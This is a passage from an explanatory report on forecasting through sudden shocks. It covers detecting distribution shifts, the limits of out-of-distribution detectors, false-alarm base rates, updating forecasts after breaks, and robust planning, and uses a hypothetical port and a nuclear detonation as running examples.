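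When Han and colleagues replayed the scores through a standard martingale, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs, though at most 9 alarms would be expected if the scores were exchangeable. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real traffic and electricity use change. But in a simulation with no change, where any alarm was false, 2 or 3 of 60 runs raised one when each forecast used fresh data, and 58 or 59 did when the data overlapped.

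Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation, provided the monitored model stayed fixed. In the real data, it greatly reduced the number of alarms. But with hourly data, the monitor would receive only one score every four days, which is very slow for detecting a sudden shock.

Han and colleagues also found that a model's adjustments can keep its monitor from detecting a change. They used a small add-on to correct a foundation model's forecasts as outcomes arrived. After a lasting change, the add-on adjusted within one forecast length and the corrected forecasts' errors looked normal again, while the uncorrected model's errors stayed high. A system that keeps adjusting itself should therefore also run a frozen copy and monitor that copy's errors, or it may never detect the change.

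### Judging one input at a time

Change-point methods need a series of observations, and forecasters would like to know straight away whether a single input is out-of-distribution. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats these as separate jobs, using martingales for changes in a process and other methods for individual outliers. Three kinds of detector are common:

- Confidence detectors look at the probabilities a classifier gives to its possible answers, which usually come from a final step called softmax. They flag an input if even the top answer gets a low probability.
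- Distance detectors look at the features, meaning the numbers a network computes just before its answer. They flag an input whose features are far from those of the training data.
- Likelihood detectors use a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag the improbable ones.

Likelihood can fail badly as a test for changed conditions, even though it seems the most direct one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained generative models on photographs of things such as animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on.

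A detector that flags only improbable data can miss some anomalies. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Yet a real run will have about 600 heads, and anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a trick. A likelihood detector would rate that sequence as the most normal one possible. Similarly, a model can assign a higher probability to readings from a broken sensor that repeats an average value for hours than to real data.

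*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar data is guaranteed to learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data. Learning can fail, for instance, when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. The paper also identifies narrower conditions under which learning is possible, so a detector is more likely to work if its designers can restrict what it might encounter.

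*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of all three approaches. A confidence detector measures whether the model is unsure which of the known answers is right, not whether the input belongs with the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog, and unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains both animals.

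Distance detectors have a related weakness, because a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. When the detector was given one familiar image and one dog, it rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

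A language model did no better. Li and colleagues took a BART model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets. They set the confidence detectors to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar pairs. The detectors missed more than 95% of the unfamiliar pairs from one dataset and more than 92% from the other. Flagging 5% of all pairs at random would have missed 95%. BART is old and small by current standards, and larger models do better on many such tests. But even the largest image model in the study produced features for some unfamiliar images that no detector could have used to tell them apart from familiar ones.

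Another common approach is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues point out that with enough training data, the models will converge on the same answers, even on inputs unlike any they have seen. Disagreement therefore becomes a weaker warning as the models get better at their ordinary task. Adding an "anything else" category works if its training examples resemble future surprises, which is hard to arrange for an unprecedented event.

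Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, so the exact error rates don't carry over to forecasting, but the basic limitation still applies. A detector that examines only inputs cannot react to a change that leaves them looking normal, such as the distant explosion in the electricity example. It can also raise a false alarm on an unusually cold day that is far from the training data, even though the network forecasts demand correctly. Monitoring forecast errors avoids both problems, but only once outcomes are available.

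### Warnings before a tipping point

Some systems show warning signs before they change abruptly, while forecasts of them are still accurate. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and often irreversibly. Before some tipping points, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Each measurement of the system then resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations get larger.

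When cargo at the port rises above or falls below its average, half the gap closes each month. If recovery slowed to a tenth of the gap each month, disturbances of the same size would make cargo vary about twice as much. Planners could see the variation growing before any collapse.

Neural networks can search for subtler patterns. The University of Waterloo's *Artificial intelligence may be set to reveal climate-change tipping points* describes a deep-learning algorithm meant to give early warning of runaway climate change. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (October 2026) reports progress by Caltech-led researchers on predicting irreversible shifts in the climate and other systems.

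*Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method. The researchers train a network only on data from before any tipping point, then use it to forecast far ahead. At each step they check whether the forecast obeys a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass. Beyond the tipping point, the network is outside its training distribution and its forecasts start to violate that law. The researchers treat a large enough violation as a prediction that the system will tip at that time.

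In a simplified model of low clouds that break up when carbon dioxide reaches a certain level, the method used only the conservation of mass to predict the break-up 2.45 years ahead, with an error of about 10 days. Traditional early-warning signals were unreliable in the systems studied. These results come from simulations, and the method has not yet been shown to work on observations of the real climate.

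The method also limits the false-positive rate, using a sample of the network's errors from before the tipping point. The limit cannot be lower than √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. With δ at 5%, the method needs about 400 examples to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 7%, the rate in the cloud test, and about 1.8 million to guarantee at most 0.1%.

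Early-warning signals work when a system gradually loses stability and recovers more slowly from small disturbances before it tips. They would not help with a smuggled nuclear weapon, because the threat comes from outside the port and does not affect how quickly the port recovers from small disturbances before the explosion. Checking whether cargo forecasts break physical laws would not help either, since a port can have any amount of cargo. Some natural tipping points also occur without any slowing down, for example when one large random disturbance pushes the system over the threshold.

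A visible crisis might precede an attack by a state, but measuring whether recoveries are slowing requires a long series of disturbances and recoveries, and there have been only a handful of past crises. A few leaders can also decide in an afternoon whether to attack.

### One alarm is usually false

A detonation can come without warning, so a forecasting system may depend on sensors or news reports to learn that one has happened. If a detector caught 99% of nuclear detonations and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one, most of its alarms would still be false, because detonations are so rare. Laplace's rule gave a 1.2% annual risk of wartime use, which is about 1 in 30,000 per day. At that rate, the detector would raise about 37 false alarms and about 1.2 real ones over a century, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 3%.

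A second alarm, from an independent detector of the same quality, raises the chance of a real detonation from about 3% to about 97%. Each detector is 990 times as likely to go off on the day of a detonation as on any other day (99% divided by 0.1%). The odds of a real detonation are about 0.033 to 1 after one alarm, and multiplying them by 990 gives about 32 to 1.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the starting risk. With an annual risk of 0.1%, one alarm would raise the chance of a real event to 0.3%, and two would raise it to about 73%. In a crisis where the risk had reached 1% a day, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%. False alarms are therefore most convincing when tensions are highest, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

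It also depends on the two alarms being independent. Suppose both detectors use data from the same satellite, so when one gives a false alarm, the other does too half the time. The second alarm then only doubles the odds of a real event, raising its probability from 3% to about 6%.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to make this kind of judgement on September 26, 1983. He was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

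The five reports were little stronger evidence than a single report, because they all came from one satellite system and shared one cause. Petrov also had reason to doubt them because the system was new and a real American attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. Ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, found nothing. Even so, Petrov later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

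The international network that monitors for nuclear explosions is designed to combine independent evidence. Its four kinds of station detect shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A seismic signal alone could come from an earthquake, and radioactive xenon alone could come from a factory that makes medical isotopes. If both signals point to the same place and time, a nuclear explosion is by far the best explanation, because neither of those sources produces both signals.

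Confirmation takes time, however. When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, seismic stations detected it within minutes, but a station in Canada picked up the xenon only about two weeks later. Agreement between the network's seismic, ocean and air-pressure sensors also does not rule out a natural event, since all three registered the eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai in the South Pacific in January 2022.

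A language-model forecaster that finds 20 articles about an explosion may have found one agency's report and 19 copies. If it counted them as 20 independent reports, it would become almost certain of an event that might not have happened. Tracing each article to its original source would prevent this.

### When the data stop

A shock can disable the sensors that would have detected it, but the loss of data is also evidence that something has happened. The Hunga Tonga eruption broke the undersea cable that connected Tonga to the internet, and for days the outside world had little information about the damage.

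Filling gaps in the data can make a change even harder to detect. Suppose the port stops reporting after a disaster and the system repeats its last figure of 100. The old rule also forecasts 100, so the recorded error is zero, and the CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from its running total every month. The system therefore treats missing data as evidence that nothing has changed. At a minimum, it should mark filled-in values and exclude them from every test.

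A better system would also monitor its feeds for missing reports. If each of 200 sensors misses 2% of its hourly reports, about four will be missing in a typical hour. Thirty missing at once would be almost impossible if the failures were independent, but they often aren't, because one faulty software update or power cut can silence many sensors. Silent sensors that share a software supplier but are hundreds of kilometres apart suggest a technical fault, while silent sensors from several suppliers in one district suggest that something has happened there.

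A regional outage is weak evidence of a detonation by itself but much stronger alongside another alarm. Suppose an outage would follow 95% of detonations but also happens on 1% of ordinary days. At the same 1.2% annual risk, an outage alone would mean about a 0.3% chance of a detonation. If the detector described earlier had also gone off, the chance would rise from 3% to about 76%, provided that ordinary causes of outages don't also trigger the detector.

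People can also turn sensors off. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test range released radiation, and within days several of the monitoring network's radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data. The missing data was a sign that something was wrong, although it could not be used to identify what had exploded.

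## How should forecasts be updated after a shock?

The best way to update a forecast after a shock depends mainly on how much data has come in since. Before there is any, forecasters can estimate the shock's effect from comparable past shocks. After one or a few observations, they can adjust the old model's forecasts by its latest errors, and after several more, they can re-estimate the model. Each method relies on an assumption about whether the shock will last, and if that assumption is wrong, the updated forecast can be worse than the old one.

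### Borrowing from past shocks

Forecasters sometimes know that a shock has happened before they can see its effect on the series they are forecasting. On the weekend of March 7–8, 2020, an oil price war broke out between Saudi Arabia and Russia while stock markets were closed, so analysts had until Monday to work out what it would do to oil companies' shares. In *postshock*, Wang and Eck (2026) describe software for this situation. It estimates the effects of similar past shocks, called donors, and adds their weighted average to the ordinary forecast:

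adjusted forecast = ordinary forecast + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here a₁ is the effect of the first donor shock. The software estimates it by fitting a model to that episode that includes a variable equal to 1 just after the shock and 0 before it. The software also chooses the weights, w, which normally add up to 1, so that the weighted donors resemble the present case on measures such as interest rates and market volatility just before the shock.

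Wang and Eck applied this to the American oil company ConocoPhillips. The ordinary forecast for its share price that Monday was 44.7 adjusted dollars, and the actual price was 34.1. Their five donors were four days in the 2008 financial crisis and one in November 2014, when OPEC had just declined to cut production. The weighted donors lowered the forecast to 39.1. Treating the 2014 episode as a supply shock and the 2008 ones as demand shocks, then adding both effects, gave a forecast of 33.2. That grouping makes sense, since the price war came on top of a collapse in demand, but Wang and Eck chose it with hindsight and tested it on a single day.

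The choice of donors can matter more than the weighting. Wang and Eck also forecast how volatile a fund of American financial shares would be on the day after the 2016 presidential election. The predicted variance was 6.5 times as high when the donors were the 2012 election and two episodes from the Brexit campaign as when they were three earlier American elections. The set with the Brexit episodes gave the more accurate forecast.

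Adjusting a forecast with even rough donors can be better than ignoring the shock. Suppose the effects of shocks of a certain kind have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and a forecaster has J donors with well-measured effects. Ignoring the shock adds m² + s² to the expected squared error, while adjusting by the donors' average effect adds s² + s²/J. The adjustment helps whenever m is larger than s/√J, so with four donors the average effect only has to exceed half the standard deviation. This assumes the new shock is of the same kind as the donors.

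### The 1970s and the inflation of 2021

Almost every forecaster missed the rise in American inflation in 2021, when inflation averaged 6.9%. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asked whether a forecaster in December 2020 could have done better by drawing on the experience of the 1970s, when oil shocks drove prices up. The study started with a simple equation, estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, that predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error. The table compares adjusted versions of this equation with some more elaborate models. The last column is calculated from the study's monthly figures.

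| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (actual: 6.93%) | Average monthly miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted equation | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Adding the equation's errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| Adding its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% | 2.6 |
| Re-estimating it on 1973–80 | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Giving more weight to months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% | 1.9 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% | 4.2 |
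| Model whose coefficients drift over time | 1.73% | 5.3 |

The annual average of 6.83% was almost exactly right largely because big monthly errors happened to cancel out. For October, the forecast was 4.65% and the actual figure was 11.51%. The re-estimated equation was more accurate month by month, although its annual average was further off.

The machine-learning models were trained on 128 economic series but still did worse than the unadjusted equation. Stevanović concludes that the type of model mattered less than the sample, because decades of low inflation outweighed the few years that resembled 2021. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because it had adapted to the temporarily weak prices of 2020.

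Three of the four adjustments required someone to pick the 1970s. The fourth found similar months automatically, weighting them by oil-price growth, but someone still had to choose oil prices as the measure. In December 2020, disrupted supply chains, rising oil prices and very loose monetary policy were among the reasons to pick the 1970s. But a forecaster who picked the 2008 financial crisis would have had a precedent for falling inflation. Stevanović reports having used the 1970s for forecasts in May 2021, well before most forecasters changed their minds, although the study appeared five years later. The result does not depend on one exact choice of years, since 34 of 56 alternative windows gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%.

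Automatic selection was less dependable. Weighting months by oil-price growth gave a forecast of 2.2% for inflation excluding food and energy, about the same as the unadjusted equation, but the actual figure was 5.3%. *History Rhymes* (Khanna, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a different automatic method, which retrieves past days with similar news and economic conditions, but tests it on only two stocks in one year.

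People seem to borrow from experience in a similar way. In February 2021 the median American over 60 expected 4% inflation over the next year, compared with 3% for those under 40. Stevanović asked two language models to play economists with different careers, using data available in January 2021. The models forecast 3.9% on average as economists who had worked through the 1970s and 2.4% as economists who started in the mid-2000s. They had trained on text written after 2021, so the levels mean little. But the gap suggests that a prompt about the past can change a model's forecast considerably. That is a reason to ask for forecasts based on several analogies instead of one.

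### Donors for a nuclear detonation

The donors for a nuclear detonation, meaning the past shocks used to adjust the forecast, are poor matches. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only nuclear attacks on record, and both happened in a blockaded economy that was already collapsing, in a country that surrendered within days. Other disasters share some of the effects. The Kobe earthquake of 1995 wrecked one of the world's busiest container ports. The attacks of September 11, 2001 closed American airspace and kept the stock exchanges shut until the following Monday. The Fukushima accident of 2011 led to long evacuations and the shutdown of reactors across Japan.

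A forecaster who adds up the port damage from Kobe, the market closure from 2001 and the evacuation from Fukushima, as Wang and Eck did with supply and demand, assumes that the effects don't interact. Kobe's port began to reopen within months because repair crews could work there, but crews may be unable to work near a contaminated harbour. None of the three events included the fear of a second nuclear bomb. Matching on conditions before the shock would hardly help, since the previous day's interest rates contain no information about where a smuggled weapon will explode.

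Suppose four donors had cut port traffic by 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The average cut is 40%, but a forecast for a fifth case based on that average would typically be off by about 40 percentage points. Assuming no effect would be worse, with a typical error of about 54 points. The donors therefore justify little more than lowering the forecast and making its range very wide.

### Correcting by the latest error

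Once a single outcome is available, forecasters can use the old model's own error. Intercept correction adds that error to the next forecast. In the port example, where average cargo fell from 100 to 60, the old rule's forecasts were 20 too high on average after the break. Call the ordinary random disturbance in month t e(t). The outcome minus the forecast is then −20 + e(t), and adding this to the next forecast leaves an error of:

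(−20 + e(t+1)) − (−20 + e(t)) = e(t+1) − e(t)

The 20-point bias has gone. But the new error contains two independent disturbances instead of one, so its variance is twice as large.

Whether the correction helps depends on how noisy the series is. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error is 400 + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so the correction helps only if σ is below 20. When σ is 20, both equal 800, but adding half of the last error reduces the total to 600, because it leaves a bias of 10 and raises the variance by a quarter. Averaging several recent errors also reduces the noise, but the forecaster has to wait for them.

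Differencing leads to the same forecast by another route. It rewrites the model in terms of changes, which removes the constant that the break made wrong. The port rule becomes:

forecast of y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.5 × (y(t) − y(t−1))

If cargo has just fallen from 100 to 80, the forecast is 70, the correct average for the next month. For this rule, differencing and full intercept correction are algebraically identical.

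The old rule's average miss grows towards 40 as forecasts extend further ahead, so subtracting 20 from every month's forecast leaves the distant ones 20 too high. Lowering the rule's constant from 50 to 30 and recalculating the whole path removes the bias at every distance. Adjusting the constant this way also magnifies noise, because a purely random miss of 10 in one month would move the long-run forecast by 20.

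Forecasters can keep using the donors as data arrive. Suppose that, based on past shocks, they expect the old rule's forecasts to be 30 too high, with a standard deviation of 20, and the first month's forecast is 20 too high. If the monthly noise also has a standard deviation of 20, both pieces of evidence should get equal weight, and the best estimate of the bias is 25. After four months of forecasts that average 20 too high, the port's own data should get four times the donors' weight, and the estimate is 22.

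### When the shock was temporary

The same correction makes the forecast worse if conditions return to normal. The table compares a lasting fall in the port's average cargo with a one-month disruption that causes the same initial drop. It shows average outcomes, without random noise.

| Month | Lasting fall: outcome | Old rule | Corrected | One-month disruption: outcome | Old rule | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
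| 1 | 80 | 20 too high | 20 too high | 80 | 20 too high | 20 too high |
| 2 | 70 | 20 too high | Exact | 90 | Exact | 20 too low |
| 3 | 65 | 20 too high | Exact | 95 | Exact | Exact |

After month 1 the cargo figures are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only those figures can tell the cases apart. If forecasters also lowered the constant in the rule, a long-range forecast made then would be near 60 in both cases, which is about 40 too low if the port has already reopened.

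If q is the probability that the shock will last, adjusting the next forecast by a fraction q of the error minimises the expected squared bias. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that the port has permanently lost its trade should subtract 6, which is 30% of the error, from the next forecast, and somewhat less if the data are noisy. The estimate of q has to come from outside the series, for example from engineers who have inspected the docks.

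The pandemic showed how much the wrong choice can increase forecast errors. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) tested corrections to the average forecasts from a long-running survey of American economists. They added a fraction of the last error to the next quarter's forecast and measured the change in the typical error.

| Series and period | Adding half the last error | Adding all of it |
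|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1969–2025 without 2020–22 | 14% lower | 1% lower |
| Unemployment, 1969–2025 | 16% higher | 47% higher |
| Economic output, 1969–2025 | 10% lower | 6% higher |
| Industrial production, 1969–2025 | 15% lower | 2% lower |

American unemployment rose sharply in the spring of 2020 and then fell quickly. The correction carried the spring's huge error into the next forecast, as it did in the port's one-month disruption. Over more than half a century of unemployment forecasts, the correction helps in ordinary times, but including 2020–22 reverses the overall result. Nobody in early 2020 could have known when to switch the correction off and on again.

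Most of the gains also depend on knowing the last forecast's error before making the next forecast. An economist forecasting next quarter's unemployment does not yet know this quarter's figure. When Liu and Vasnev replaced that figure with the survey's estimate of the current quarter, the best improvement for unemployment, excluding 2020–22, fell from 14% to 5%. When they used the most recent error that was actually known, it fell to 1%. For output, industrial production and inflation, the gains over the same period nearly disappeared. After a detonation, official statistics might take much longer than usual, so corrections would have to rely on faster sources such as card payments or ship positions.

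A correction whose size is learned from past errors can be slower to adapt than one fixed at one half. In one of Liu and Vasnev's simulations, errors suddenly stopped persisting from month to month, and corrections started to make the forecasts worse. Over the first 12 periods, the fixed correction raised the average squared error by 14% and the learned one by 35%. When errors became more persistent instead, both corrections helped, but the fixed one helped more.

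### How much old data to keep

After several months, a forecaster can re-estimate the model on recent data, but must decide how far back the data should go. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows that including data from before the break can improve forecasts. The older data bias the estimates but also reduce their variance, and when there are few observations since the break, the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

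Suppose a forecaster estimates a port's new average from five months of data, and monthly figures vary independently around the average with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimate when the forecaster adds months from before the break.

| Old months added | Average fell by 10 | Average fell by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 69 | 111 |
| 3 | 64 | 275 |
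| 100 | 95 | 1,455 |

Including three months of data from before the shock improves the estimate if the shift was small, but even one month makes it worse if the shift was large. After a shock as big as a nuclear detonation, forecasters should therefore estimate the affected series using only data from the break onward, however few observations that leaves. They can keep using the older data for series that the shock hardly affected.

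Forecasters rarely know exactly when a smaller break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann consider several responses, including choosing the window of past data that would have best forecast the latest outcomes and averaging forecasts from many windows. Averaging is somewhat less accurate than using the ideal window, but it protects against relying on a very bad one.

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, measured how the timing of a break affects the accuracy of three forecasting methods that use history differently. They work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used. They generated 300 artificial monthly series at a time, then regenerated the same series with a single sudden shift in level, so any difference in accuracy came from the break. One method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing,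 fits the whole history but can give more weight to recent months. NHITS, a neural network, takes only the latest 18 months as input.

The table shows how much each method's error rose, on a scale where the errors without a break were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72.

| Position of the break | Same month last year | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
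| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |

The neural network was the most accurate method without a break, but a break six months earlier nearly tripled its error, to more than twice that of AutoETS. Old breaks left AutoETS permanently slightly less accurate, but it had almost recovered after six months. All three methods did badly one month after the break. A forecaster who chose among them by their accuracy in calm years would pick the neural network, whose error rises most after a recent shock.

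### What to do with the crisis months

After a shock passes, its extreme figures stay in the data and can distort a model for years. In the pandemic, employment and output moved many times further than usual for a few months, and economists had to decide how to handle those months' data.

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) used a model of 11 American economic series that they had built years earlier. The model did poorly in the second quarter of 2020. Once they excluded the crisis months from the estimation, its later forecasts were about as good as the median professional forecaster's.

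In *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2022), Lenza and Primiceri kept the crisis months in the data but allowed the shocks in those months to have a much larger variance. This gives noisier months less weight in the estimation. A month whose shocks have ten times the normal standard deviation counts about a hundredth as much as an ordinary month, so the estimated relationships are about the same as if that month had been dropped.

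Lenza and Primiceri argue that dropping the data from the shock may be acceptable for estimating relationships, but that forecasts then vastly understate the uncertainty, because the model has no information that anything unusual has happened. Their approach includes the extra volatility and lets it fade gradually. If the standard deviation starts at ten times normal and the excess halves every month, it is 5.5 times normal after one month and 3.3 times after two. A forecast range that would be ±20 in calm conditions is then ±110 after one month and ±65 after two. With only one comparable episode, though, the data contain little information about how fast the volatility should fade.

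Both approaches assume that the old relationships will return. That was reasonable for much of the economy in 2020, but it could be badly wrong after a nuclear detonation, because the months a forecaster would discard or discount as abnormal might be the only ones from the new regime. The forecaster can limit this risk by estimating the model both with and without those months, and choosing between the two versions only when later data clearly favour one.

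### Intervals that widen after misses

Correcting the central forecast does not ensure that its range is right. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), adjusts the range after every outcome. It builds a prediction interval from the model's past errors. For a target miss rate of 10%, the interval starts out wide enough to have contained 90% of them. It then updates the miss rate used for the next interval:

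a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − error(t))

Here a is the target miss rate, a(t) is the rate in use at time t, and error(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The number g sets how quickly a(t) adjusts. A miss lowers a(t), which widens the next interval, and each success narrows it slightly.

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row therefore take the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. No finite interval corresponds to a negative miss rate, so the method returns an infinite one. Because an infinite interval contains every outcome, each period counts as a success, and the interval stays infinite for the seven periods the rate takes to climb back to zero.

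In the worst case, every finite interval would miss. The method would then settle into a cycle of one finite interval that misses followed by nine infinite ones, which cannot miss but are uninformative. Its coverage would exactly match the 90% target. In practice the finite intervals also widen as errors from after the shock enter the record, so the cycle should not last. Still, these intervals need to be judged by their width as well as their coverage.

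Gibbs and Candès prove, without any assumption about how the data behave, that the average miss rate over T periods differs from the target by at most (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g)/(gT). With the numbers above, this bound is 19/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target therefore takes 380 periods, which is about a year of daily forecasts or 32 years of monthly ones. The guarantee provides almost no information about the first weeks after a shock, and because it covers an average over time, the misses can all fall within the same two weeks.

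### Weighting several forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a shock will last can run the old model and the corrected one side by side and shift weight towards whichever does better. The usual rule multiplies the weight of each model (called an "expert" in this literature) by a factor that is smaller the larger its latest loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The weighting rule adapts slowly when a break follows a long calm period. Suppose two forecasts, the old port rule and "no change", start with equal weights, and each month the better one's weight doubles relative to the other's. If the old port rule does better for 20 months, the weight on "no change" falls to about one in a million. If a break then makes "no change" the better forecast, its weight takes another 20 months to get back to half.

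The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth proposed in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), prevents this by redistributing a small part of the total weight after each update. If 2% is shared equally between the two experts every month, the weight of the "no change" forecast never falls below about 2%, and it rises above half in the sixth month after the break. The drawback is that the worse expert always gets a little weight in calm conditions. A larger share speeds up the switch but gives the worse expert more weight.

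Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, used weighting to limit the damage corrections can do to a forecast. Their method leaves the original forecaster unchanged and combines it with two correctors. One learns a stable pattern of errors from plentiful older data, and the other keeps learning from recent outcomes. If the corrections make the forecast worse, the method shifts weight back to the original.

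Across 28 pairings of datasets and models, the change in error ranged from a 0.15% increase to an 11.5% reduction. Kim and colleagues also corrected the official day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. The combined correctors reduced the average squared error in every zone, by up to 57%, but single correctors raised it by as much as 102% where the official forecast was already accurate.

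Grid operators publish a quick estimate of demand and later a settled figure. When the correctors learned from the quick estimate, the combination improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones, judged against the settled figure, because all the experts that learned from the estimate shared the same bias. Figures released in the days after a detonation would probably need much larger revisions than ordinary demand data.

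The weights also cannot change until outcomes arrive, so when forecasts are made 12 months ahead, the first one made after the shock cannot be scored for a year. The theoretical guarantee is also weak over short periods. For a standard version of the rule with three experts, no delay and losses scaled between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 0.02 over 1,000 periods, but by up to 0.21 over 12. The 0.15% figure comes from Kim and colleagues' tests and does not guarantee similar performance after a sudden break. All of these methods fail if every expert is wrong in the same direction, so at least one expert should be built to respond quickly to a change in level.

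### Adapting a neural network

Developers can also let a neural network keep learning while it is in use, which is called test-time adaptation. Most versions leave the main network unchanged and update small added modules as outcomes arrive. This works like intercept correction with many more parameters, so it can adjust to a shock that changes weekday patterns as well as the average, but it can also fit noise.

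Kim and colleagues tested one such method, TAFAS, which another team published in 2025. It adjusts a model's forecasts using the part of each outcome observed so far, before the full forecast period ends. On the same base model, it reduced error by 17% on exchange rates but increased it by 7.3% on electrical transformer data. For a large electricity dataset, its added modules had 50.4 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 37,000 in Kim and colleagues' own method. A few days of data after a shock are too little to determine millions of parameters, so the modules mostly keep what they learned before it.

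Pretrained transformers and other time-series foundation models can adapt without changes to their weights because their input includes a series' recent history. If the training data included many series with abrupt breaks, a model can learn to discount the history before a sudden drop. Developers often create such series artificially, and Sprangers and colleagues report that several recent foundation models were trained partly or wholly on generated data.

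There is only slight evidence that adding regime changes to the training data improves forecasts. Sprangers and colleagues trained two small non-transformer models on artificial time series, leaving out one family of generators at a time. Leaving out the family with sudden regime switches and extreme values raised errors on real data by about 1%. They call the finding provisional because an earlier run gave the opposite result, and most of the real series they tested on were not in crisis.

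A model that adapts from context still relies on its training data to estimate whether a shock will last. Suppose that 80% of the sudden drops in those data soon reversed. Given one month of low cargo, a network trained on squared error would forecast a near-full recovery, as if q were 20%. That forecast would be sensible after a strike but not after a nuclear detonation at the port.

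## How can plans survive a failed forecast?

A plan can survive a failed forecast if its expected losses are tolerable under any probability the evidence allows, or if a workable alternative is still available when the forecast fails. Both protections usually require some sacrifice in normal times, so planners have to decide how much to sacrifice to guard against a shock whose probability they can't estimate precisely.

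### A choice between two plans

Suppose a company imports all its goods through one port. Plan A keeps this arrangement, which costs nothing extra in a normal year but 1,000 if a shock closes the port. Plan B reserves space at a second port, which costs 10 in a normal year but limits the total cost of a shock to 200. If p is the probability of a shock in the coming year, the expected costs are:

- Plan A: 1,000p
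- Plan B: 10(1 − p) + 200p

Plan B is cheaper on average if p is above 10/810, or about 1.2%. If the shock is a nuclear detonation, we can't tell from the evidence whether p is above or below that. Laplace's rule put the annual risk of wartime use at 1.2%, almost exactly the break-even point, and most of the specialists' estimates were lower.

Wrongly choosing A can cost more than wrongly choosing B. If the true probability is 0.1%, B costs about 9 a year more than A. If it is 4%, near the top of the range consistent with 80 quiet years, A costs about 22 more than B.

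Minimax regret is a rule for making this choice without probabilities. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it performs than the best plan for that scenario. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

| Plan | Regret in a normal year | Regret after a shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule picks B, which looks sensible here, but it can lead planners to overpay for protection against unlikely dangers. If the second port cost 700 a year instead of 10, B's largest regret would be 700, and the rule would still pick it. But B would then be cheaper on average only if the chance of a shock were above 47%.

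The choice also depends on which scenarios the planner thought to list. Suppose the planner adds an earthquake that destroys only the second port, costing the company 900 under plan B and nothing under plan A. B's largest regret is now 900, so under the rule the planner switches to A, however unlikely the earthquake is.

A defender of the rule can reply that planners should apply it to a range of probabilities instead of a list of scenarios without probabilities. In the original example, if p can be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%, the largest expected regret is about 22 for A and 9 for B, so the rule picks B. If B costs 700 a year, it picks A. This answers the objection that the rule makes planners overpay, but someone still has to justify the 4% upper limit, and the earthquake would need its own range.

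### Testing a plan against many futures

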